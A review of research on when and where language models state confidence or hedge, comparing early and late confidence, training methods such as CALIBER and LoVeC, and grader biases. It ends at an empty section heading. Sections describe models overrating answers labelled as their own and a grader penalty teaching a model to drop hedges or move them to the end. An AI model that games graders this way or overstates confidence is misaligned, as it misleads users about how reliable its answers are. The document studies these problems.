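Suppose someone asks an assistant when the library opened. If the reply starts with "I'm not sure, but", the model has committed to the doubt before writing a date. It can only estimate how likely it is to get this question right:

early confidence = P(correct | question)

The vertical bar means "given". A hedge written after the answer can take more into account:

late confidence = P(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

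Confidence stated before an answer can differ from confidence stated after it whenever the model might answer in more than one way. For example, a model might write 1931, the right date, in six attempts out of ten and 1934 in the other four. Before it answers, its best estimate of the chance that it will be right is 60%. Once it has written 1934, its confidence should reflect how likely 1934 is to be right, and its reasoning may contain a clue, such as confusing the opening with a later extension.

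An inline hedge can be early or late. The model writes "probably" before the date in "The library probably opened in 1931" and after it in "The library opened in 1931, probably".

### Writing order and display order

Even when a hedge opens the visible answer, the model may have worked out that answer before writing the hedge. Many models write out their reasoning first, and a product can hide that reasoning from the reader. In the hidden part, the model can settle on an answer such as 1931 and find a reason to doubt it, then begin the visible answer with "I'm not sure, but".

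In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train a model to write a confidence score after every sentence. A second model then rewrites the response, replacing the scores with worded hedges that suit the subject and the audience. Because the second model works from the finished text and all its scores, it could put a hedge before, inside or after the claim.

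A developer can therefore show a well-informed hedge first, but the user has to wait for it. An assistant that displays each word as the model writes it would have to hold back the answer until the confidence estimate was ready.

### Two ways to score stated confidence

Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups by stated confidence, usually ten, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of its answers that were right. The ECE is the average of these gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

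ECE = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |share right − average confidence|

The Brier score is the squared score used earlier to rate a reader's belief in the date. Here it is the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), averaged over all its answers. Lower is better on both measures.

Take the ten attempts at the library's opening date, six of them right. An early statement of 60% gets a Brier score of

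0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

Now suppose that the model instead states its confidence after each attempt, and gives 90% when the date is right and 20% when it is wrong. The score falls to

0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.022

| | Always 60%, stated early | 90% if right, 20% if wrong, stated late |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.14 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.022 |
| Chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 50% | 100% |

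The early statement has a perfect ECE but doesn't help the reader tell a right date from a wrong one. The late statement has a worse ECE, because it is slightly too low for right answers and too high for wrong ones, but it is far more useful. A low ECE is of little use without the measure in the last row, which researchers call AUROC and write as a number from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning chance.

### CALIBER's two statements and two targets

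Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models to state their confidence twice in each response, once before reasoning and once after answering. During training, the model makes 32 attempts at each question. The target for the early statement is the share of those attempts that were right. The target for the late statement is the result of the attempt it follows, either 1 or 0. Each attempt then earns a reward with four equally weighted parts:

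reward = answer right (1 or 0) + format right (1 or 0) + [1 − (early − success rate)²] + [1 − (late − result)²]

With the library's numbers, a right answer with an early confidence of 60% and a late confidence of 90% scores 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.99 = 3.99. A wrong answer with an early confidence of 60% and a late confidence of 20% scores 0 + 1 + 1 + 0.96 = 2.96. The first term, which rewards a right answer, matters because a model can get the full score for late confidence by giving a wrong answer and stating 0%.

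Finlay and colleagues argue that each statement needs the target that matches its position. The case is strongest for the late one. If developers trained it on the success rate, the model would get full marks for saying 60% after every attempt. The more useful pattern of 90% and 20% would lose an average of 0.118 points:

0.6 × (0.9 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0.2 − 0.6)² = 0.118

The reward would teach the model to ignore what it had learned by answering. Using the wrong target for the early statement should do less damage. If developers trained the early statement on individual results, the target would be 1 six times and 0 four times. The training signal would be noisier, but the single number with the smallest average squared error would still be 60%.

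Training the early statement was difficult for another reason. The training method reinforces attempts that receive higher rewards than other attempts at the same question. All 32 attempts share the same target for the early statement, so similar early statements receive similar rewards, and differences in the other rewards outweigh the small differences between them. The early statements soon narrowed to a handful of values. Finlay and colleagues therefore began with a stage that trained only the early statement and the format. This stage took 400 of the 500 training steps for a model with 7 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) and 100 steps for a model with 30 billion.

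### What happened when confidence moved

The models trained on 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers. Finlay and colleagues compared CALIBER with simplified versions of four earlier methods (CoCA, COREA, RLCR and DCPO), each of which states confidence only once. They also trained a model for accuracy alone. These are the results on 1,000 other maths problems. CALIBER's figures are for its late statement only.

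| Position of the statement and its target | 7B: ECE | 7B: Brier | 7B: AUROC | 30B: ECE | 30B: Brier | 30B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for accuracy only | 0.211 | 0.210 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.166 | 0.528 |
| Early, success rate (CoCA) | 0.070 | 0.151 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.143 | 0.508 |
| Late, success rate (COREA) | 0.079 | 0.142 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.114 | 0.787 |
| Late, this attempt's result (RLCR) | 0.092 | 0.142 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.110 | 0.807 |
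| Late, average of both targets (DCPO) | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.115 | 0.811 |
| Both, each with its own target (CALIBER) | 0.028 | 0.130 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.797 |

These versions of CoCA and COREA give the clearest comparison of positions because they share a target and differ in where the model states its confidence. The smaller model gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one 79% of the time when it stated its confidence late, and 68% of the time when it stated it early. For the larger model, the figures were 79% and 51%. The larger model's early confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, even though its ECE was one of the best in the table. The model had learned to give nearly the same number every time, like the constant 60% in the library example.

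On the smaller model, CALIBER's expected calibration error (ECE) was half that of the best earlier method. On the larger model, its ECE was the lowest by only 0.001, and two earlier methods were slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. At both sizes, CALIBER's accuracy was within 2 points of that of the model trained only for accuracy.

CALIBER's advantage was clearer on subjects outside its training. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the larger model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.025, compared with 0.090 for the best earlier method. The training made the models less overconfident, but they still overestimated their knowledge of obscure facts. On SimpleQA, which tests such facts, both models answered only about 5% of questions correctly, while CALIBER's late statements averaged about 35% confidence on the smaller model and 45% on the larger.

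Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets. On questions outside maths, the swap raised the ECE of the late statement in all six comparisons, for example from 0.111 to 0.256 on trivia questions with the larger model. On maths problems, the swap did slightly better than CALIBER on the smaller model (0.024 against 0.028) and much worse on the larger one (0.087 against 0.022). The larger model's swapped run also divided its training steps differently, so the targets may not explain the whole difference. Because these scores cover only the late statement, they provide little evidence about which target suits the early one.

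The larger model's early statements would make poor opening hedges. On maths problems, its stated confidence averaged 94% before right answers and 91% before wrong ones, compared with 87% and 65% when stated after the answer. On SimpleQA, it averaged 88% before both right and wrong answers. The smaller model's early statements were more informative, at 79% before right answers to the maths problems and 63% before wrong ones, but its late statements still separated right answers from wrong ones better.

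### Asking current models before and after they answer

Even without this kind of training, models also tend to give better confidence estimates after answering than before. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models on factual, logical and mathematical questions. Each model first estimated its chance of answering correctly, under instructions not to solve the problem yet. It then answered and estimated the chance that its answer was right.

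| Model and subject | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, facts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, maths | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, facts | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maths | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

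Stating confidence after the answer gave a lower ECE in 19 of the 21 comparisons (seven models on three subjects) and a higher AUROC in 20. Many of the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs, but nearly all favoured the later statement. The most striking gain was Claude's on maths, where its confidence did not distinguish the problems it would get wrong until it had tried them. The main exception was Claude on logic, where its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well after it had answered.

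The two requests also differed in wording, so position may not explain every difference in the results. Only the early one included instructions for the model to consider the number of steps and how it might fail. Kale also selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of any set. The ECE could be quite different in ordinary use, where a strong model may be right far more often.

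Kale set the models to pick the most probable next word each time, so the question already determined the answer, and an early confidence estimate could in principle have been as good as a late one. The late estimate was better because the model had by then computed the answer.

A program that examines the model's internal activity can get some of the benefit before the model answers. Kale trained simple predictors on the internal activity of the five open models, some using activity from before the answer and some from after it. On factual questions, the early predictors had an ECE of 0.161 and the late ones 0.104. Training early predictors to imitate the late ones lowered their ECE to 0.133, closing about half the gap. A developer could use such a predictor to choose an opening hedge before the model writes anything, and would avoid needing a late estimate, which costs 2.2 to 2.5 times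 as much. However, the predictors didn't work reliably on kinds of questions they hadn't been trained on, so one trained on trivia might fail on maths.

### When the model assesses its answer

A model that states its confidence after answering might assess the answer only when asked how confident it is, or it might assess the answer as it finishes writing it and store the result. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated these possibilities mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, using trivia questions with short answers.

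Researchers altered the model's internal activity at different points in the text and recorded how its stated confidence changed. Altering it at the line break straight after the answer raised or lowered the confidence the model stated later. The same alteration one step later had no effect. In another test, they copied the activity at the line break from a question where the model's confidence was low to one where it was high. The second question and its answer stayed the same, but the stated confidence fell.

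They also blocked the model from attending to the question and answer while it stated its confidence, but this had no more effect than a control. In a version with a very short prompt, blocking attention to the line break had a clear effect. The model had evidently made its assessment by then and was retrieving it.

Kumaran and colleagues found that interventions just before the answer had no effect on stated confidence. This fits Kale's finding that models do better after answering, because a model that opens with a hedge, without reasoning first, has not yet made an assessment to base it on. But Kumaran and colleagues always asked for confidence after the answer, so they didn't study how a model decides to write "I'm not sure, but" at the start.

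### A bias towards the model's own answer

Stating confidence after the answer also has a drawback. In a chat, the model receives the conversation as messages labelled as the user's or the assistant's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) put the same answer to a multiple-choice question in either the assistant's message or the user's, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

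Across six open models, confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The average difference was 18 percentage points when the model gave a percentage and 27 when it chose a phrase such as "very high", which the researchers converted to a number. Expected calibration error (ECE) was also higher, by 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for phrases. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, by 11 points for percentages and 22 for phrases. The bias may be surprising, since assistants are known for agreeing with their users.

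The researchers did this with all four options for each question, including ones the model would never have chosen. The label alone raised its confidence. Since only one option can be right, the four confidence figures should add up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315% on average when the answers were labelled as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked, and to between 135% and 243% when the answers were labelled as the user's.

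The bias varied greatly in size. For percentages, it was 35 points in Qwen3 30B but under 2 in Llama 3.1 70B. As a simple remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as if the user had supplied it, then asking the model for its confidence. This requires a separate request after the model has answered, so it suits a hedge that the product adds afterwards, wherever the reader sees it.

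*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) raises a different doubt about confidence stated after the answer. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence. Later, each model saw its own answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

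That gap could arise even if stated confidence is an honest but imprecise estimate of correctness. For example, if a model withdraws every answer below 50% confidence, its confidence will predict withdrawals perfectly. Kumaran therefore compared stated confidence with the probability the model had assigned to its chosen option, which separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, and statistically removed the part of stated confidence that this probability could explain. In the four models that didn't reason before answering, what remained still predicted withdrawals (a median AUROC of 0.64 for confidence given in words) but not correctness (0.49).

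Confidence stated after an answer seems to partly reflect how likely the model is to stick with that answer. This conclusion assumes that the probability the model assigns to an option captures most of its evidence about whether the option is correct, which is plausible for multiple-choice questions but much less so after a long chain of reasoning. Kumaran didn't compare the models' own answers with anyone else's, so his result doesn't confirm the bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found.

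These problems reduce the advantage of stating confidence after the answer but don't remove it. In Kale's tests, the prompt described the answers as the models' own, and the models still usually did better when rating them than before answering. Training can also target overconfidence directly. Under CALIBER's reward, a model loses 0.81 points for stating 90% confidence after a wrong answer and 0.04 points for stating 20%.

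### Hedges woven into a claim or added after it

A hedge can match the model's own uncertainty even if the answer turns out to be wrong. Researchers call such a hedge faithful. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, use a score that Yona and colleagues introduced in 2024:

faithfulness = 1 − average over claims of |decisiveness − confidence|

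Decisiveness is how certain a claim sounds, from 0 to 1. Confidence is the share of the model's repeated answers to the same question that don't contradict the claim. If seven of ten answers don't contradict the date 1931, the model's confidence in that date is 0.7.

Suppose the model's confidence is 0.7 for the library's opening date and 0.98 for both the designer and the flood. Suppose also that readers take "likely" to mean a confidence of 0.65 and a plain statement to mean full certainty.

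| Version of the answer | Gap for the designer | Gap for the date | Gap for the flood | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| "Likely" on the date only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| "Likely" on every claim | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

Hedging everything scores worse than hedging nothing here because it makes two firm claims sound doubtful. The unhedged answer still gets 0.89 because most of its claims are firm, so a model that never hedged could score well on easy questions. To prevent this, researchers group answers by the model's confidence and weight each group equally. On this adjusted score, 1 is perfect, and a model whose hedges are unrelated to its confidence gets 0.5.

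Eikema and colleagues' method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, creates training examples from the model's own answers. They collected ten answers to each of 5,654 factual questions, measured how far the answers agreed, and added a phrase to each expressing the matching level of confidence. The phrases ranged from "impossible", for confidence of 0.1 or less, to "certain", for confidence above 0.9. In one version of the training data, another model worked the phrase into the claim, while in the other the phrase followed the claim as a separate sentence, such as "It is likely." They then trained three models on each version and tested them on new questions.

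| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for uncertainty | Trained on woven hedges | Trained on appended hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Woven hedges were more faithful on all three models. For Tülu, training on appended hedges was no better than asking the untrained model to express uncertainty. The advantage of woven hedges was smaller when Eikema and colleagues tested OLMo 2 13B on two other sets of questions, where woven hedges scored 0.76 and 0.77 and appended ones scored 0.74 on both.

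The result appears to favor inline hedges over closing ones, although most of the inline hedges in the published examples open the sentence, as in "It is very likely that Woody Allen was the director", so the model writes them before it gives the answer. This makes the result more surprising, because a model that hedges after stating its claim should have more information for judging its confidence.

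Eikema and colleagues suggest that hedges woven into the answer are easier to learn because they read more naturally. Another possible explanation is that an opening hedge influences the claim that follows it. A model that has written "It is very likely that" can then choose the name it would give most often, whereas a hedge added at the end has to fit a name the model has already written. GPT-5, which judged how decisive each answer sounded, may also have interpreted the two formats differently.

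The appended sentences may have done worse because of how they expressed the doubt. A lack of information at the end of the answer is unlikely to be the reason, since a score produced at that point was faithful. In a third version, OLMo 2 13B read the question and finished answer and produced a numerical score separate from the text. The score's faithfulness was 0.81 on the original type of question and 0.78 on the other two sets, slightly better than that of the woven hedges.

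Faithful answers can be strange to read. After training on woven hedges, 54% of OLMo 2 13B's answers to the original type of question were hedged as "impossible" or "almost impossible". One reply was that Bryan Elsley was "unlikely" to have directed a certain film, with no likelier name offered. The hedge may accurately reflect the model's uncertainty, but "I don't know" would serve a user better. The training also lowered the 13B model's accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points.

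### A score after every sentence

Long answers need more than one confidence statement. In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. Each score applies to the sentence before it, so it is clearer what the score covers than with a single hedge at the end. However, if a sentence makes two claims, one score cannot show different confidence in each.

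A fact-checking model rates each sentence from 0 to 1 for factual accuracy, and the training rewards confidence that matches the rating. LoVeC uses a logarithmic reward instead of CALIBER's squared one. Apart from scaling, the reward for a sentence is

f × log(c) + (1 − f) × log(1 − c)

where f is the factual rating and c is the stated confidence, converted to a number between 0 and 1. For an entirely false sentence, f is 0 and only the second part counts. If stated confidence in that sentence rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the squared penalty goes from 0.81 to 0.98, while the logarithmic penalty doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. The logarithmic reward therefore discourages near-certainty about false claims more strongly, and it gave better calibration when the researchers compared the two.

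Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on long answers about people, places and other subjects. They compared LoVeC with LUQ, an established method that generates several answers and checks how well they agree. The table shows Brier scores for two versions of LoVeC. One learned from scores for its own newly generated responses, and the other from pairs of responses in which only one response had accurate confidence scores.

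| Method | WildHallucinations | Biographies | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ | 0.145 | 0.200 | 0.167 |
| Imitating examples with accurate scores | 0.089 | 0.166 | 0.194 |
| LoVeC, trained on fresh attempts | 0.060 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| LoVeC, trained on pairs | 0.063 | 0.092 | 0.103 |

LoVeC was also about 20 times faster than LUQ because it wrote the answer and the scores in one pass. Its scores were about as good when it rated a text it could not change, so the improvement didn't depend on choosing safer claims.

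A number after every sentence would clutter an ordinary conversation. Zhang and colleagues chose numbers partly because other programs can process them easily, for example to remove sentences with low scores. For human readers, a developer could add a rewriting step like the one Liu and colleagues use.

LoVeC trains its confidence scores against the facts, while Liu and colleagues train theirs mainly against the model's consistency. They also ask the model to predict how well its scores match its consistency, and strengthen the training signal from good responses when that prediction is accurate. The choice of target matters most for mistakes the model makes every time. If it always wrongly gives 1934 as the library's opening date, a reward based only on consistency favours stating that date with full confidence, while a reward based on fact-checking favours a low score.

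## Testing whether an assistant places its hedges well

A developer who trains a model to hedge also needs to test whether it hedges the right claims. A single score for the whole answer can't show this.

### Three claims and one score

Suppose an assistant makes three claims about an imaginary bridge: Rosa Vane designed it, it has five arches, and it opened in 1887. The model's confidence in these claims is 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, respectively. The faithfulness score introduced earlier is 1 minus the average gap between how certain each claim sounds and how confident the model is in it.

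| Version | How certain the three claims sound | Average gap | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hedge that weakens everything | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | (0.35 + 0.30 + 0.20) / 3 | 0.72 |
| Closing disclaimer that changes nothing | 1, 1, 1 | (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.60) / 3 | 0.75 |
| Inline hedge on the year | 0.95, 0.95, 0.45 | (0 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 3 | 0.97 |
| Inline hedge on the designer | 0.45, 0.95, 0.95 | (0.50 + 0.05 + 0.55) / 3 | 0.63 |

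The inline rows are based on the assumption that plain claims sound slightly less than certain when the answer hedges something else. If those claims sounded fully certain, the hedge on the year would score 0.93.

Suppose the test compares only averages. The model's average confidence is 0.75, and both inline versions sound 0.78 certain on average, so both score 0.97, even though one of them hedges the designer's name, where the model's confidence is very high, and states the uncertain year as fact.

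Scoring each claim fixes that problem, but the result still depends on which claims the grader applies a hedge to. The opening hedge scores slightly worse than the useless disclaimer because the grader applied it to all three claims. If the grader applied it only to the claim about the designer, it would score 0.65. A closing "I'm not certain about this" scores 0.72 if it makes all three claims sound 0.6 certain, but 0.88 if it does so only for the year, which comes last. A grader can therefore change how the positions rank by assuming a different scope, and only evidence from readers can show which assumption is right.

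### How automatic graders treat hedged answers

Researchers often use a language model, called an LLM judge, to grade responses. Some judges grade only the response as a whole, so their scores don't show which claim a hedge covers. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), the judge rates hedging from 1 to 5, and in *Jagged Judges* (2026), it labels the response "hedged" or "not_hedged". Both judges count opposing arguments as hedging, which makes sense for checking whether a model takes a clear position.

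Judges can also mark an answer wrong because it contains a hedge. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave five judges a question, a reference answer and an answer to mark, then added hedges without changing the facts. The table covers 844 GPT-4 answers that people had marked right.

| Judge | Plain answers marked right | Hedged answers marked right |
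|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

Human markers were steadier, with 87.3% accuracy on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones in a smaller test of 100 answers in each form. The judges' penalty for hedging was also large enough to reverse a comparison between models. Llama 3 70B chose the stronger model's answers 58.6% of the time when neither side hedged, but 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to them.

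These judges are now old, but newer reward models, which score answers during training, have a similar bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them with answers that began with "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. All five scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

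Graders don't always penalise hedges. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined GPT-4V's ratings of answers about images. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions as the rejected ones. The expression with the largest imbalance in the published figures was "suggest", which can describe what a picture implies as well as express doubt. A developer should therefore test the grader in use rather than assume it penalises hedges.

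None of these studies compared the same hedge in two positions. Lee and colleagues' examples include both "I'm not sure, but" at the start and "but I'm not completely certain" at the end, but they don't report separate results for each. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models favoured high confidence scores, but it always put the score after the answer. Fein and colleagues tested an opening sentence and, separately, a closing label of "low", "medium" or "high" confidence. These two tests used different wording and measured different things, so they can't show which position a reward model penalises more.

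The closest evidence about position comes from advertising. *LLMAdBench* (2026) compared where people and LLM judges prefer an advert to appear in an AI answer. The leading judges favoured the end most for both labelled and unlabelled adverts, with one exception in one condition. Claude Opus 4.6 gave end placement 0.688 of its overall preference for unlabelled adverts and 0.846 for labelled ones, while people gave it 0.281 and 0.364. Although the study tested adverts rather than hedges, this gap is a good reason to test hedge placement with readers rather than LLM judges.

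### How a penalty could move a hedge to the end

Training makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score well. Suppose a grader gives an answer 10 points without a hedge, 9 with a closing hedge and 7 with an opening hedge. The model will learn to stop hedging. If the developer then gives no points to uncertain answers without a hedge, those answers will score highest with a closing hedge. The model will learn to put its hedges at the end, even if nobody has checked whether readers notice them there.

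Some published grading rules already contain preferences like these. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores disclaimers in medical answers from 1 (best) to 5. One brief disclaimer "appropriately placed at the end" gets a 2, while disclaimers at the opening, middle and close get a 4. A model trained to lower this score could start by gathering its warnings into one final line, then drop that line too. Xu and colleagues used the scale only for evaluation, and it does not penalize medically appropriate caveats. Their judge matched human scores on all 230 answers checked, but nearly every answer scored 1, so the match is weak evidence of how well the judge scores placement.

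The same researchers approach placement differently in a prompt they wrote to make medical answers more informative. They tell models not to add stock disclaimers at the start or end, and to work any necessary medical limits into the answer itself.

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract grading rules from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. One rule from the UltraFeedback dataset calls for the main answer in the first sentence "without preamble or hedging", and another calls for the model to state uncertainty "within the first two sentences". An answer can satisfy both by making its claim first and hedging straight afterwards. That works when the answer is a single date, but in an answer with twelve claims, it could put a hedge about the eleventh claim in the second sentence. The rules summarise differences that a model identified between answers,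 so they are weak evidence that people want hedges in this position.

Some evidence suggests that training on preferences changes how often models hedge. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while the base and instruction-tuned versions did the opposite. This fits the idea that a penalty discourages hedging, but it doesn't show that training changes where hedges appear in an answer.

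Fein and colleagues reduced the penalty by calculating the average difference between a reward model's internal activity on hedged and plain answers, then removing that component before the model produced its score. Afterwards, the reward models still scored plain answers higher on questions where they could identify the right answer, but scored hedged answers higher where they couldn't. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The correction could be useful, but they didn't train an assistant with the corrected scores to see whether its hedging improved.

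### Whether a hedge word has a stable meaning

To score a hedge, a grader needs to know how certain it sounds to readers. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, 2025) asked people to rate how certain hedged sentences sounded, from 0 to 100, then tested how well programs could predict the ratings. GPT-5's typical error was about 13.5 points with a direct prompt and about 17 with a prompt from earlier research on faithfulness. A small model trained on human ratings was off by about 7 points.

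Readers disagree more than those figures suggest. Tao and colleagues discarded ratings far from the average for each confidence level, then kept only sentences with at least three remaining ratings, which left 1,622 of the original 10,000. A grader trained on the remaining ratings learns what a hedge means to fairly typical readers, but not how much readers differ.

A model may also use the same word for different levels of confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 datasets. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence across all the sentences that contained it, where confidence again meant how consistent a sentence was with the model's repeated answers. They then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

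For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from other datasets. If "probably" corresponded to a confidence of 0.70 on one dataset, an error of 0.26 would put it at 0.44 or 0.96 on another. Every model did worse across datasets, with errors of 0.12 to 0.29, compared with 0.08 to 0.16 within a dataset.

The order of the hedges seemed more stable, mainly because the researchers counted "no hedge" as one of the expressions. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking on every dataset, removing it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 0.86 to 0.39 and Qwen3 32B's from 0.88 to 0.27. Those models were fairly consistent about whether to hedge, but much less consistent about which hedge to use.

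A placement test should therefore measure the model's confidence in each claim directly rather than infer it from the hedge. Liu and Cohan's method also has a problem with closing hedges. If "I'm not certain about this" is its own sentence, the method measures confidence in that sentence rather than in the claim before it.

### Finding the doubtful claim

Testers can check whether a hedge is in the right place only if they know which claim is doubtful. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer stating that Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901. She won the physics prize in 1903. The answer as a whole gets an uncertainty score of 0.52, from which readers can't tell what to check. Scored separately, the phrases get 0.08 for "Polish physicist", 0.12 for "the Nobel Prize" and 0.81 for "1901".

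The program finds uncertain phrases in an answer and scores them using the model's internal activity. It ranked a more uncertain phrase above a less uncertain one about 91% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. A tester could use it to find the phrase that most needs a hedge, then check whether the assistant hedged that phrase or another one.

The program learned from how often a model's repeated answers failed to support each phrase, so it can miss an error that the model makes every time. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek Flash got nine of 99 trivia questions wrong, and on four of those nine it repeated the same wrong answer in all three further attempts.

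Meyer and colleagues also had the model write five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence score for every claim. Average confidence was 0.919 for claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.830 for those it contradicted. The second group had only five claims, so the gap is a rough estimate. An automatic judge had marked 20 claims as contradicted, but the researchers overturned 15 of those verdicts after reading the evidence. A test that relied on the judge would have rewarded the model for hedging claims that were true or merely unconfirmed.

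### Measuring what people do

Even a perfect faithfulness score wouldn't show whether people use the hedge. *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measures reliance directly, using the trivia game described earlier. People play for points, see only the opening words of an AI agent's reply, and choose whether to rely on the hidden answer or look it up. The researchers then calculate how often people relied on the agent after each opening phrase.

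Each of the three experiments had 50 participants, who made 60 or 90 decisions. Everyone played with more than one agent, so the researchers could compare each person's behaviour across agents. People relied less on a moderately confident phrase when the agent usually sounded very confident than when it usually sounded unsure. They also relied about 10% more on answers to questions involving calculation. Adding a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by 1.7% on average.

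These results show that people's reaction to a hedge depends on what the agent said before and on the words around the hedge. In a test of position, if one group saw more hedges than another, or if a greeting separated the hedge from the answer in only one version, the resulting difference in reactions could look like an effect of position.

The original game can't test the position of a hedge because the phrase always comes first and users see no answer that a hedge could follow. But its method of counting decisions instead of asking for opinions can also be used with complete answers.

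### An experiment that changes only the position

A direct test would use the same claims and the same hedge in every version of an answer and vary only the hedge's position. The hedge should name the claim it covers, so that moving it doesn't also change its scope.

| Position | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Opening | "The opening year is uncertain. Rosa Vane designed the bridge. It opened in 1887. It has five arches." |
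| Inline | "Rosa Vane designed the bridge. It opened in 1887 (the opening year is uncertain). It has five arches." |
| Closing | "Rosa Vane designed the bridge. It opened in 1887. It has five arches. The opening year is uncertain." |
| Separate | The three plain sentences, with "The opening year is uncertain" in a box beside them |

A fifth group would see no hedge. The box should be visible without a click and use the same type size as the answer, because in earlier experiments a note's position often also affected how hard it was to find. The whole answer should appear at once, so that nobody can act on it before seeing a closing hedge.

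Each participant would be in one group and prepare leaflets from 20 answers about invented places. Ten answers would be short, with three claims each, and ten would be long, with twelve. At each length, the hedged claim would be right in five answers and wrong in five, and all the other claims would be right. The hedge would therefore correctly mark the only claim that might be wrong. The hedged claim should come near the beginning of some answers and near the end of others, so that neither an opening nor a closing hedge is always closer to it.

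Participants would choose whether to print each claim, leave it out or spend ten seconds opening an archive entry that gives the true answer. They would earn money for each correct claim they printed and lose money for each wrong one. In the *REL-A.I.* game, by contrast, points didn't affect participants' pay.

The main outcomes would be:

- Reliance: how often people print the doubtful claim when it is wrong, and how often they leave it out when it is right.
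- Checking: how often they open the archive entry for the doubtful claim, and how often they needlessly open the entries for other claims.
- Delayed memory: whether, a week later, they remember the claim and remember that the assistant was unsure of it.

The test should measure memory on a separate set of answers, because someone who has looked up the opening year may remember the archive entry instead of the hedge, and some groups will probably look up more years than others. Participants could read ten extra answers without access to the archive, and the memory questions would cover only those.

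A second experiment could replace the hedge with "This is uncertain" and ask another set of readers how sure the assistant sounded about each claim. Their ratings would show which claims people think a vague hedge covers in each position. The ratings would also replace the numbers assumed in the faithfulness calculation for the bridge.

### How many people it would need

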